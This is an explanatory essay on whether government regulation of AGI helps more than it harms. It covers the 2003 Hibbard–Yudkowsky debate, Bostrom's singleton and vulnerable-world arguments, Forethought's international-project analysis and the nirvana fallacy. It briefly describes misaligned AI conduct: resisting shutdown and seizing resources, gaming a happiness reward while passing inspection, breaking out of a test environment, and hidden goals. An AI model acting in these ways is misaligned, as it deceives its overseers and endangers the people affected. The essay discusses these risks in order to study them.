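# Whether Government Regulation of AGI Can Do More Good Than Harm

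## The question and how it was first argued

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. Many researchers who study the prospect of such AI think it is dangerous, and some of them want governments to intervene. Others are equally concerned but expect governments to make the danger worse. The two groups have disagreed for more than twenty years, at least as much about governments as about AI.

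*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), covers roughly three kinds of fear about AGI. The first is misuse, where somebody uses AGI to develop weapons or plan a political takeover. The second is loss of control, where the system acts in ways its owners never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system indifferent to people could do them great harm while pursuing a mundane goal. The third is concentration of power, where the AGI works exactly as intended, but for a small group that no longer needs anyone else. A rule that reduces one of these risks can increase another. For example, restricting AGI to very few people makes misuse harder but concentrates power further.

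Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that something has to ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or that the unsafe ones cannot do much damage. A careful company can take responsibility only for its own machines, which is why the question of government regulation arises.

Regulation means binding rules on the development or use of AI, backed by penalties, so a company's voluntary pledge does not count. The mildest form is disclosure, which requires developers to publish their safety plans or report their accidents. Audit rules require outside examiners to check that a developer does what it claims. Liability lets courts make a developer pay for harm after it happens. Under licensing, nobody may train or release a covered model until an official decides it is safe enough. A state monopoly allows only a government project to do the work, and a ban forbids it to everyone, including the government.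 "Regulation of AI" can mean any of these, though they require very different things of the state, from reading a report to shutting down an industry.

### The exchange of 2003

An early argument over whether government regulation of AGI could work was between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, on public mailing lists in May 2003. Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who wrote visualisation software and had published a book on superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both expected a "singularity", a time when machine intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels, and both thought it could go badly wrong.

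Yudkowsky had already argued against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent AI. He thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the safety problem. A committee would enforce whatever its members found plausible, which in his experience meant some "unbreakable" command like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He considered such commands useless once a machine had stopped wanting to be safe. In his view, a review board would do good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that benefit had to be weighed against the chaos the board would cause everywhere else.

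Yudkowsky's most durable point was that an inspector can check that a design includes a named feature, but the feature may be there in form only. He compared a safety law to a law ordering programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into cleanly separate parts. A programmer who does not grasp the idea will produce something that looks modular and probably isn't. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could objectively verify and that would also guarantee a safe AI. If Congress tried, he expected the result to be "completely unworkable". He preferred to pick the project he favoured, in practice his own institute's, and speed it up.

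Hibbard attacked this position on 9 May 2003 in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, arguing that an AI will carry the values of the institution that builds it, whatever its programmers would prefer. In his view, corporations will build AIs that value profit, and governments will build AIs that value political and military power. An individual researcher may have the breakthrough idea, but wealthy organisations will acquire it through publication, hiring or purchase, or a government will seize it. The most powerful AIs will run on five-billion-dollar computers, which an individual researcher could not afford. Hibbard concluded that only elected government, pressed by a strong public movement, could make such organisations build AI that serves everyone, and he wanted an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules.

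Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, under the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that Hibbard had picked the wrong danger. He argued that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but somebody might do it by mistake, by building a mind whose goals differed from the ones its makers thought they had specified. In his view, a company that set out to build an AI devoted to profit would be a threat because it did not know how to give an AI any goal reliably, and people who fought over which values to install were fighting over who got to commit suicide. Yudkowsky listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all, including that government workers can tell from a design whether it is safe. He admitted that he could not write adequate rules either, because no guidelines he knew how to produce would protect a project whose researchers did not already understand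 enough to have written them.

Hibbard (2003) replied in the same thread on 11 May that he had never called AI safety a sure thing, and that officials already regulate the design of nuclear plants. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nuclear inspectors work from an engineering theory that they share with the industry, and in 2003 nobody had such a theory for the goals of an AI. Hibbard said the American public had stopped the construction of new nuclear plants because it doubted their safety. That is evidence that a democracy can halt a technology it distrusts, but much weaker evidence that officials can tell a safe design from an unsafe one when the designers can't.

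The two men were mostly talking about different failures. Hibbard's remedy fits if the problem is that companies will want the wrong thing, because votes and penalties can change what is profitable. But if nobody knows how to build the right thing, a penalty only gives people a reason to look for a technique that may not exist yet, which is useful but not enough to support Hibbard's argument.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own AGI project, suggested that the real disagreement was over how quickly AI would take off. Hibbard (2003) quoted him at the start of a message dated 26 May. In a "hard takeoff", one system finds a radical design, improves itself and outpaces everyone else before anyone can respond. In a "soft takeoff", true AI arrives gradually, and only in that case might government regulation and careful peer review be relevant. Goertzel expected something in between, which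 did not reassure him.

Hibbard accepted the framing. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, with the singularity years or decades after that, and he agreed that regulation would be moot if the takeoff were too fast for governments. He also thought regulation would be counterproductive at the stage research had then reached. But he saw only three possible policies. He considered a ban technically impossible and politically unlikely, and he judged that leaving AI unregulated would produce unsafe AI with a probability close to 1.0. He therefore favored regulation as the least bad option. Most of his case rests on that probability, which he supported with an argument about motives but no calculation. A reader who puts the probability at 0.2 should be much more selective about which rules to accept.

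So far, the pace of AI development has fit Hibbard's view better than the hard-takeoff view. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard predicted that people would get to know machines below the human level, through voice interfaces and household robots, and that a real political debate would follow. That debate has begun, though before household robots became common. But Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a takeoff might be soft for ten years and then turn hard.

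### Hibbard's draft rule

Yudkowsky issued his challenge on the same day as Hibbard's long message: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government attempted to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that no advocate of AI regulation he had put the challenge to had been able to meet it. Hibbard (2003) took it up three days later, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine whatever he wrote.

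Hibbard's rule covers any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Such a machine must start with human happiness as its only reward. He defined learning as a change over time in a machine's responses to inputs, and happiness as whatever a program classifies as happiness after experts in human behaviour have trained it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed 10^15 for N, based on the opinions of various experts. He wanted a number high enough to leave ordinary heavy computing unregulated, and low enough that machines below it would not be significantly more intelligent than humans. Harmless learning programs that needed more operations a second could get exemptions case by case, with inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

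He described a strict and a looser version of enforcement. Under the strict version, only a government project modeled on the wartime Manhattan Project may develop learning machines above the limit. Private contractors can take part, several designs can compete, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science oversee a review of every design. The project's huge budget would also draw talented designers away from outlaw work. Under the looser version, the government also licenses private projects. Inspectors work within the design teams, and the designers must convince them that the design complies.

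Regulators would also have to detect violations. Hibbard observed that chips are everywhere but few factories make them, so manufacturers could build a control into every chip above a certain power, set at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. The control would detect when many such chips were working together on one tightly connected problem and stop them unless the owner held an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the state could ban open sale of those chips and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres. Police would cultivate informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and people fall out. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate regulation and inspection. These measures would be needed only until the singularity,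 after which safe AIs would take over the problem.

This proposal answers the challenge better than its reputation as a mailing-list sketch might suggest. It has a scope, a duty, an inspector and a way to catch evaders. That makes it specific enough for a reader to identify the parts that are wrong.

The first problem with Hibbard's rule is its limit of 10^15 operations a second. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that a single chip did around a billion operations a second, so the limit then meant about a million chips. By November 2012, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the fastest supercomputer had reached 10^16, ten times the limit, and nothing running on it was close to human intelligence. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2022, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that AI work uses. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their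 time, run tens of thousands of such chips. The comparison is loose because different ways of counting operations do not convert neatly, but a factor of ten thousand is large enough that the limit would still be far exceeded if the conversion were off by a lot. If enforced today as written, the rule would require an exemption for a single chip running a harmless learning program.

Hibbard's guess falls within the range of estimates of the brain's capacity that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, from 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. But speed is a poor measure of intelligence. Hibbard partly recognized this, since he listed a project reaching human level on just 10^11 operations a second among the "wild cards" that might upset his plan. An agency could revise the number, and later compute thresholds, which mostly count the total operations used to train a model, also need revising. The definition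 of learning also leaves a gap. A finished model whose internal settings no longer change arguably does not "learn", so its owner could claim to be free to run it at any speed.

The prescribed goal is a deeper problem. Yudkowsky objected at once that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could collect its reward by drugging people into euphoria, and could collect more by replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins that show the right signs. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to do this or calculated that it would lose if it tried. Hibbard (2003) quoted this objection in his answer of 30 May.

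If he was right, an inspector inside the design team would see a machine that makes people happy and certify it, having fully complied with the law. The test would give reassuring results for as long as anyone could run it.

Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn from its model of the world that lasting human happiness comes from family, food, freedom and meaningful work. Similarly, he argued, a baby starts with simple responses to warmth and milk and ends up loving its mother. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. His argument assumes the point at issue, because a machine can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue what its designers actually rewarded.

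In May 2006, in a message on *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), Hibbard was still calling for regulation tied to a public movement, with treaties for intelligent weapons. But the next month Hibbard (2006) wrote to Yudkowsky that he repudiated "supervised learning of hard-wired values", which is the core of the goal in his draft. His later note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), concerns the column where he had first sketched the idea. If Congress had adopted the draft in 2003, every lawful machine above the limit would have had to have a goal that Hibbard disowned within about three years. Yudkowsky remarked that if he were given to passing regulations he would prohibit Hibbard's design, so two of the few people then thinking hard about the problem would have written opposite laws.

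Hibbard's ideas about enforcement have held up better than the part of his rule that relied on a theory of safe design, which he got wrong. He expected advanced AI to come out of enormous, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and it does. There are still few chip factories. Officials might therefore be able to carry out a law that requires them to find and inspect big projects.

### Who can be trusted to decide

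The technical dispute also involved a simpler disagreement about democracy. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote on 29 May that democracy confers no infallibility, and that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to choose between trusting their elected representatives and trusting the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky held that AI must obey strict design constraints or bring disaster, and in *Open Source AI* Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments did not. The only alternative he could see was for the institute to build its own AI and have it take control before governments or richer competitors could act. His objection is fair, because distrust of Congress does not by itself make a small private group trustworthy or likely to finish first.

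Nine years after the first exchange, the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the subject with Hibbard in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard now distinguished the technical risk that AI escapes all human control from the political risk that it lets a small group dominate everyone else, and said the political risk worried him more. He asked how to educate the public and build a movement. Muehlhauser thought history suggested that an educated public might not decide wisely on something so complex. Hibbard pointed to successes in the environmental, consumer-safety, civil-rights and arms-control movements.

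Neither of them developed the examples, which need closer examination. In most of those cases, people could see the harm or were already suffering it before the law changed, whereas the worst outcomes from AGI might allow no second attempt. Arms control is the closest match, because governments acted to prevent a war that had not happened. Muehlhauser also conceded that intelligent, well-educated experts may think just as poorly as laymen about these matters. This weakens the institute's older position more than Hibbard's, because the 2001 case against regulation relied on the brightest researchers getting it right.

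They did agree that economic and political incentives would make AGI very hard to slow down. Muehlhauser thought it might still be possible, and suggested persuading a few key researchers or getting superintelligence treated as a weapon of mass destruction. But he acknowledged that governments that took superintelligence that seriously might start an arms race.

By 2015 opinion near the institute had shifted. Sotala, who worked at the renamed institute, and Yampolskiy put regulation among the responses they considered most promising for the medium term. This was modest support, because their list also included merging humans with machines and confining AGIs so that they cannot affect the world, and they wrote that the most effective regulatory approach "remains unclear". They backed regulation mainly because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios, and because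 international regulation has succeeded for many technologies.

Their list of difficulties is longer. A single uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has drawn a clear line between AGI and ordinary software. Interest groups will lobby, some to speed AGI up and some to slow it down. Developers who think the fears are overblown may do no more than the letter of the law requires. They described one proposed treaty as possibly the most detailed proposal so far. Under it, experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern", and states would then have to regulate or suspend it. The proposal did not specify what the regulation would require, which is what Yudkowsky had asked for.

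Yudkowsky, who many years later came to support an international treaty, meant his challenge as a refutation, but it is more useful as a test. It is also fairer than his 2001 objection that no law could guarantee a safe AI, a standard that hardly any law meets. In 2003 he asked only for a rule that would improve the chances if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard's aim, that powerful AI should serve human happiness, is easy to support, but his text is much harder to defend once actual inspectors have to apply its number and approve a happiness detector. A proposed law should be judged the same way, as a stated rule that an actual government will try to enforce.

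## What a rational, democratic world government could do

The case for regulating AGI is strongest when the regulator is a perfect government, one that is well informed about AI, acts in everyone's interest, answers to the public and governs the whole world. No such government exists or is close to existing. Working out what it could do is still useful, because readers can then ask how much of that a real government would manage.

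A world government could end races between AGI developers. Suppose two developers would each like to spend another year on testing, provided the other does the same. If each suspects that the other will go ahead anyway, waiting means losing to somebody less careful, so both go ahead, though both would have preferred the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a wartime example in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition and it would have taken ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have tested the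 bomb anyway.

A careful company or state cannot get out of this position alone. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* argues that even if one scientist solved the safety problem, another company or country could still rush ahead. A world government could order everyone to wait, and could check that they did.

The regulator could then set a common pace for AGI development, with stops for testing at agreed stages. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, places a high value on pauses of even a few months at a time while capabilities are rising quickly. The regulator could also choose the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences exist before the threats. If one company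 alone drops a dangerous line of work, it mostly leaves that work to competitors.

Developers also impose risks on people who have no say. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of halving world output for ten years. The world produces roughly $110 trillion a year, so the disaster would cost about $550 trillion, and the expected cost of the release is $55 billion. The company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. The release is therefore an excellent bet for the company, but other people bear almost all of the expected loss. A court could not fix this afterwards, because the company could not pay the damages. A government acting for everyone could charge for the risk in advance, or forbid the release until the risk is much smaller. A national government has less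 reason to do so, because most of the people who would suffer are not its citizens.

Safety research has a milder version of the same problem. If a company discovers how to make AGI reliable and publishes the result, its competitors benefit as much as it does, so each company has a reason to spend too little and hope that others will spend more. Economists call such research a public good, and the usual solution is to pay for it with taxes.

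Finally, the ideal regulator could share the gains from superintelligence. The forum post *The perpetual technological cage* argues that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggests that a world authority created before anyone has a decisive technological lead could divide the benefits more fairly than one set up by whoever gains that lead. That seems right, if only because people agree more readily to share benefits while they might still miss out on them.

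### Singletons and the urn of inventions

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Even a moral code might count, if it spread everywhere and its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. A singleton need not be a vast bureaucracy, and it can contain people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms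 to nation states and beyond.

The ideal regulator is a much narrower idea than a world government. It needs the power to control dangerous AI everywhere, but it has no obvious need to run schools or move borders.

Whether the world needs even that much depends on how dangerous technology gets. According to the blog of CWPS (2025), the argument for the urgency of world government from 1914 to 1960 was the growing gap between technological risk and control. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more careful version of this argument. He pictures invention as pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have not drawn one yet because they have been lucky, and they cannot put a ball back.

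The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Many people and governments also act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

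How much a world government would help depends on how the damage happens. In the scenario Bostrom calls "easy nukes", anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The main remedy is extremely intrusive policing within each country, and global governance matters because a single country that refused to police would endanger everyone. In "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can do enormous damage, and each has a strong incentive to do it before the others can. Domestic policing does not help when the state itself is the problem, so this case calls for global governance. So does "worse global warming", in which many people each do a little harm for a small private gain, and every state would rather the others made the sacrifices. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into such an act.

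By contrast, a world government would not have prevented the case he calls "surprising strangelets," in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Even with full coordination, everyone involved would have agreed to run the experiment, and a world government would have approved it.

AGI could plausibly fit any of these descriptions. A freely available model that helps anyone build a weapon resembles easy nukes. A race between developers or states that fear each other resembles safe first strike, and Bostrom mentions artificial intelligence as one possible source of that danger. If millions of firms each hand a little more control to machines because it saves money, the result is more like worse global warming. An AGI whose hidden goals nobody detects is closest to the strangelets. The case for world government is therefore much stronger for someone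 mainly worried about races than for someone who thinks the experts might all be wrong.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he gives no overall verdict on global governance. He doubts that it is safe to wait until a danger is obvious, because negotiations over common problems can take decades and the interval between a clear warning and a catastrophe might be very short. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet after decades of effort they managed only limited disarmament. But Bostrom also notes that only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima, partly thanks to treaties. International agreements were therefore worth having even without a world government, at least for a technology that was difficult to copy.

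### If the first AGI project becomes the government

Bostrom was mostly discussing a world authority that people would create on purpose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as closer to work in progress than a finished paper, considers whether one might arise unplanned. Suppose a project learns how to make an AGI pursue the goals it is given. By default, the project's governing board would choose those goals. If the AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm every other power without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. The board would then give up power only if it chose to.

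Forethought admits that this is speculative. To end up governing everyone, the project would need progress that was fast, long-lasting and concentrated within the project, and the rest of the world would have to fail to stop it in time. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government has much more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project would face opposition only from other countries, which might threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. A coalition that included the chip-making countries would have fewer opponents, so the project is more likely to succeed if more countries join.

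Forethought nevertheless prefers a public project involving several governments, if this outcome is a serious possibility. Company boards were not designed to hold political power and have never been tested at it. A private AGI might answer to the chief executive, or at best to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Democratic government is the best method anyone has tried for controlling political power, and it has more legitimacy than a company board. Forethought also expects a government to seize a successful private project eventually, probably in haste and without consulting other countries.

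A simple calculation supports involving several governments in an AGI project. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four would have to cooperate to do it, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the four leaders are independent, which is doubtful because one war or election trend can affect them all. The calculation also applies only to decisions that need four governments. In Forethought's companion proposal, the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes and a simple majority settles most questions, so it can decide those alone. Major decisions, including what goals to give the AGI, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members, which is a real check on the United States if it respects the rule.

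The reasons against a public project are also substantial. Forethought expects that it would concentrate power more, carry a greater risk of abuse and innovate less than well-regulated private companies would. Governments face fewer checks than companies do, and they might handle the technical danger less competently. An international project would be more bureaucratic than one run by the United States alone, and might find it harder to keep secrets. The author tentatively favours an international project, but says that the preference for a public one holds only to the extent that the world-government scenario does, and leaves out other considerations.

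Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, offers an alternative much closer to present arrangements. Corporations would build AGI under rules set by a government, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. According to the wiki-style summary *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, one of his reasons is that property rights have a practical track record that newly designed governance schemes lack. Bostrom says he does not hold the view with great conviction. His model still needs a government to set and enforce the safety rules, so that government's competence still matters.

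Forethought wants any arrangement to be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which began on interim terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, negotiations for the definitive agreements started in 1969 and the agreements took effect in 1973. But unlike Intelsat, whose members kept their armies, a project that had become a world government could ignore its own expiry date, and nobody outside it would be able to object.

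### Four assumptions

An ideal regulator would know enough, want the common good, answer to the public and have authority everywhere. A real government can fail on one of these conditions and do well on another, and still provide some of the benefits.

A government that does not understand AI can still end a race, because ordering everyone to stop training large models takes much less understanding than approving a safe design. It can also divide up profits, pay for research, and learn more about AI by requiring developers to disclose what they know. But it cannot set a sensible pace or put a price on the risk, because it cannot tell when the danger has passed. It could rely on other people's judgement. *The perpetual technological cage* quotes a statement on superintelligence that calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the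 public strongly supports it. That works only if the scientists are right. Prescribing a design without understanding it is worse than doing nothing, and a world government would impose a mistake like the one in Hibbard's draft rule on every country at once.

If the government understands AI but looks after itself, the public can no longer count on a share of the gains. Rulers might also accept risks to everyone else for the sake of their own wealth or power. But even a thoroughly selfish world government has reason to prevent a race that could kill its own members. Bostrom accepts that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on the rest in an emergency. The main objection is then that such a state might abuse its power.

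A well-meaning government that didn't answer to the public could deliver all the benefits, but the public would have no way to hold it to them if it changed its mind or its successors were worse. It would also lack the right to make the largest decision, which is whether anyone should build AGI at all. Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that a democratic public should make that decision, and they distinguish democratic control from the "democratic inputs" that AI companies invite. A company that asks for the public's opinion still controls the agenda. They want public oversight and a strong, publicly funded developer that would exist alongside the companies and work only in the public interest.

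Accountability to the whole world is hard to specify. Forethought points out that with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating more digital citizens. Democracy and wisdom may also conflict in a world government. Forethought reports a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way of governing, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join its project.

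The remaining assumption is that the government has authority over the whole world, and no existing government does. A competent national government can require disclosure and make its own companies pay for risks. It can stop those companies from racing one another, which helps a good deal if most frontier developers are in its territory. It can share the gains among its own citizens and fund safety research, which will also help foreigners if it publishes the results. But it cannot end an international race or set a pace for other countries. If it slows only its own companies, it can delay them only by the length of their lead before foreign companies catch up. Treaties might achieve some of what a national government cannot do alone, even without a world government to enforce them.

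### No rival to correct its errors

Someone could accept all four assumptions and still not want a world government. Well-informed and well-meaning authorities make mistakes, and Bostrom himself warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, some of its people leave, and other countries overtake it and show what to do instead. Under a single world authority, people would have no other country to move to or learn from. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it, but that protection would depend on the singleton staying good.

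In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann develop this into a general preference for decentralisation. They regard civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They think its lack of an overall goal keeps it safe, because no single party can impose its own. They take from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that "Who should rule?" is the wrong question, and that people should first ask whether there has to be a single ruler. Their model is the American Constitution, whose drafters were mainly trying to avoid tyranny. Checks and balances make a government slower, but they think the protection against tyranny is worth it.

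They mainly object to a single AI taking over the world, however benevolent its designers, rather than to government regulation. They even approve of building codes that require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. The Constitution they admire set up a government with divided powers, so their argument supports a divided regulator at least as well as it supports having no regulator.

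Peterson and colleagues' alternative for dangerous nanotechnology, meaning machines that manipulate matter atom by atom, is a network of automatic monitors that watch one another and physically act against any that misbehave. Once in place, the network would hold an effective monopoly of force. By Bostrom's broad definition, it might well be a singleton, though a decentralized one. The difficulty is building it everywhere at the same time. Whichever side is ready first may be tempted to attack, and fear of this could make the other side attack sooner. Peterson and colleagues write that they "see no simple answer" to this problem, which is close to the one Bostrom wants global governance to solve.

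Also, rival countries can learn from each other's mistakes only when the damage is local and someone survives to learn from it. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a fishing boat, and the scientists corrected their theory. If the earlier calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere had been wrong, no country would have survived to correct it.

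Whether a single authority is safer than many developers depends on whether the others can contain one developer's failure. Suppose ten independent developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody survives. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent, so a single authority could be nine times as likely to fail as each developer without increasing the overall risk. But if the other nine could contain any one failure, all ten would have to fail together to cause the disaster. That is extremely unlikely if they are independent, so the single authority would be far more dangerous. Peterson and colleagues expect many AIs and institutions to restrain the occasional bad one, as in the second case, while Bostrom fears a technology for which one failure is enough, as in the first.

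Nobody knows which of these describes AGI, and the answer may differ between systems. This uncertainty is a reason to keep any worldwide authority narrow. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent the worst outcomes, and he says that power need not extend to making states cooperate on anything else. For mistakes the world could survive, competition between countries and companies is still a good way to find out who was wrong.

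## How to weigh a rule against having no rule

Governments fall short of the ideal regulator, and so do companies left to decide for themselves how careful to be. People who argue about AGI often examine one closely and assume the other will work well. The economist Harold Demsetz criticized this kind of comparison in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He objected that writers on policy present the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He called this the nirvana approach, and most people now call it the nirvana fallacy. He wanted people to compare the real arrangements open to them and choose the one likely to fall least short of the ideal.

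The economist Harold Demsetz criticized Kenneth Arrow's argument that private companies spend too little on research because it is risky, so the government or another body not guided by profit should pay for it. Demsetz replied that Arrow had examined only the companies and had not shown that the government would do better, a mistake he called the "grass is always greener" fallacy. His "free lunch" fallacy is treating a remedy as if it costs nothing, and his "people could be different" fallacy is condemning an arrangement for problems that only better-behaved people could avoid. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) adds that a textbook cure for a market failure still has to get past self-interested legislators and regulators.

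Demsetz had made the same mistake himself, according to *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013). Two years earlier, he had concluded that private property works better than common property. He had counted the cost of getting a whole community to agree on rules for a shared resource, but did not try to estimate the cost of dividing it into private holdings. Cole warns that people who reason this way keep switching between remedies, calling for government when the market fails and for the market when government fails.

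Both sides of the AGI dispute compare a realistic version of what they oppose with an idealised version of what they favour. Advocates of regulation compare actual companies, which hurry and cut corners, with imagined officials who know what to require. Sceptics compare actual officials with an imagined market in which careless companies reliably lose customers.

### Markets as the alternative

The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang applies Demsetz's argument to AI policy in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025). He complains that people who want licensing or audits list companies' failings without explaining why officials would do better, given that officials lack expertise and react slowly. His example of a free lunch is a 2023 Chinese measure that, as he reads it, tolerates no risk of illegal output. He thinks it makes chatbots refuse so many requests that the public loses much of the chatbots' value.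 He also criticises proposals to require chatbots to always tell the truth, or to explain their decisions more fully than any human official can.

Zhang is right to demand that proposals compare having a rule with having none, and many don't. But his own comparison is lopsided. He writes that companies "under sufficient market forces" will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", but he doesn't show that the market forces on AI companies are sufficient. He says elsewhere that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement. That may well be enough for a chatbot that invents quotations, but it is much less reassuring for a model that serves customers well and breaks out of its test environment, because customers don't see the tests. Zhang also wants policymakers to compare AI with the ordinary world, where people live well with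 many risks. This makes sense for bias or misinformation, which people can adapt to, but not for extinction.

In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel likewise praises "regulation by markets", arguing that companies have strong reasons to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputation. One of his examples is OpenAI's commitment of 20 per cent of its computing power to Superalignment, a safety project. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Broughel does accept regulation where existing law is inadequate and the market failure is substantial, so his disagreement with the advocates is mostly about whether AGI is such a case.

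The reputation argument depends on how often customers find out about unsafe development. In a race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team earns nothing in a round if outsiders catch it developing unsafely. If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, it earns on average 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much as a careful team, where p is the chance of getting caught. The careless team therefore earns more whenever p is below one in three. For a fault that appears only inside the company, p could be far lower.

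### The baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the proposed rule. It includes existing law, lawsuits, customer pressure, precautions companies take on their own and, in the United States, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The case for a rule should rest only on what it changes. If every frontier developer would run a certain test anyway, a law requiring it adds paperwork but also makes the test harder to drop, which may still be worth something.

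The no-rule baseline can also include a later law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 2026) described several AI bills circulating in Congress, with no consensus on what a final bill would contain. If Congress rejects one of them, it may therefore pass a different law a year later. That law could be better if its drafters know more by then, or worse if they write it in a panic after an accident.

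Without regulation, companies will probably take too few precautions, because other people would bear most of the harm and competition pushes companies to hurry.

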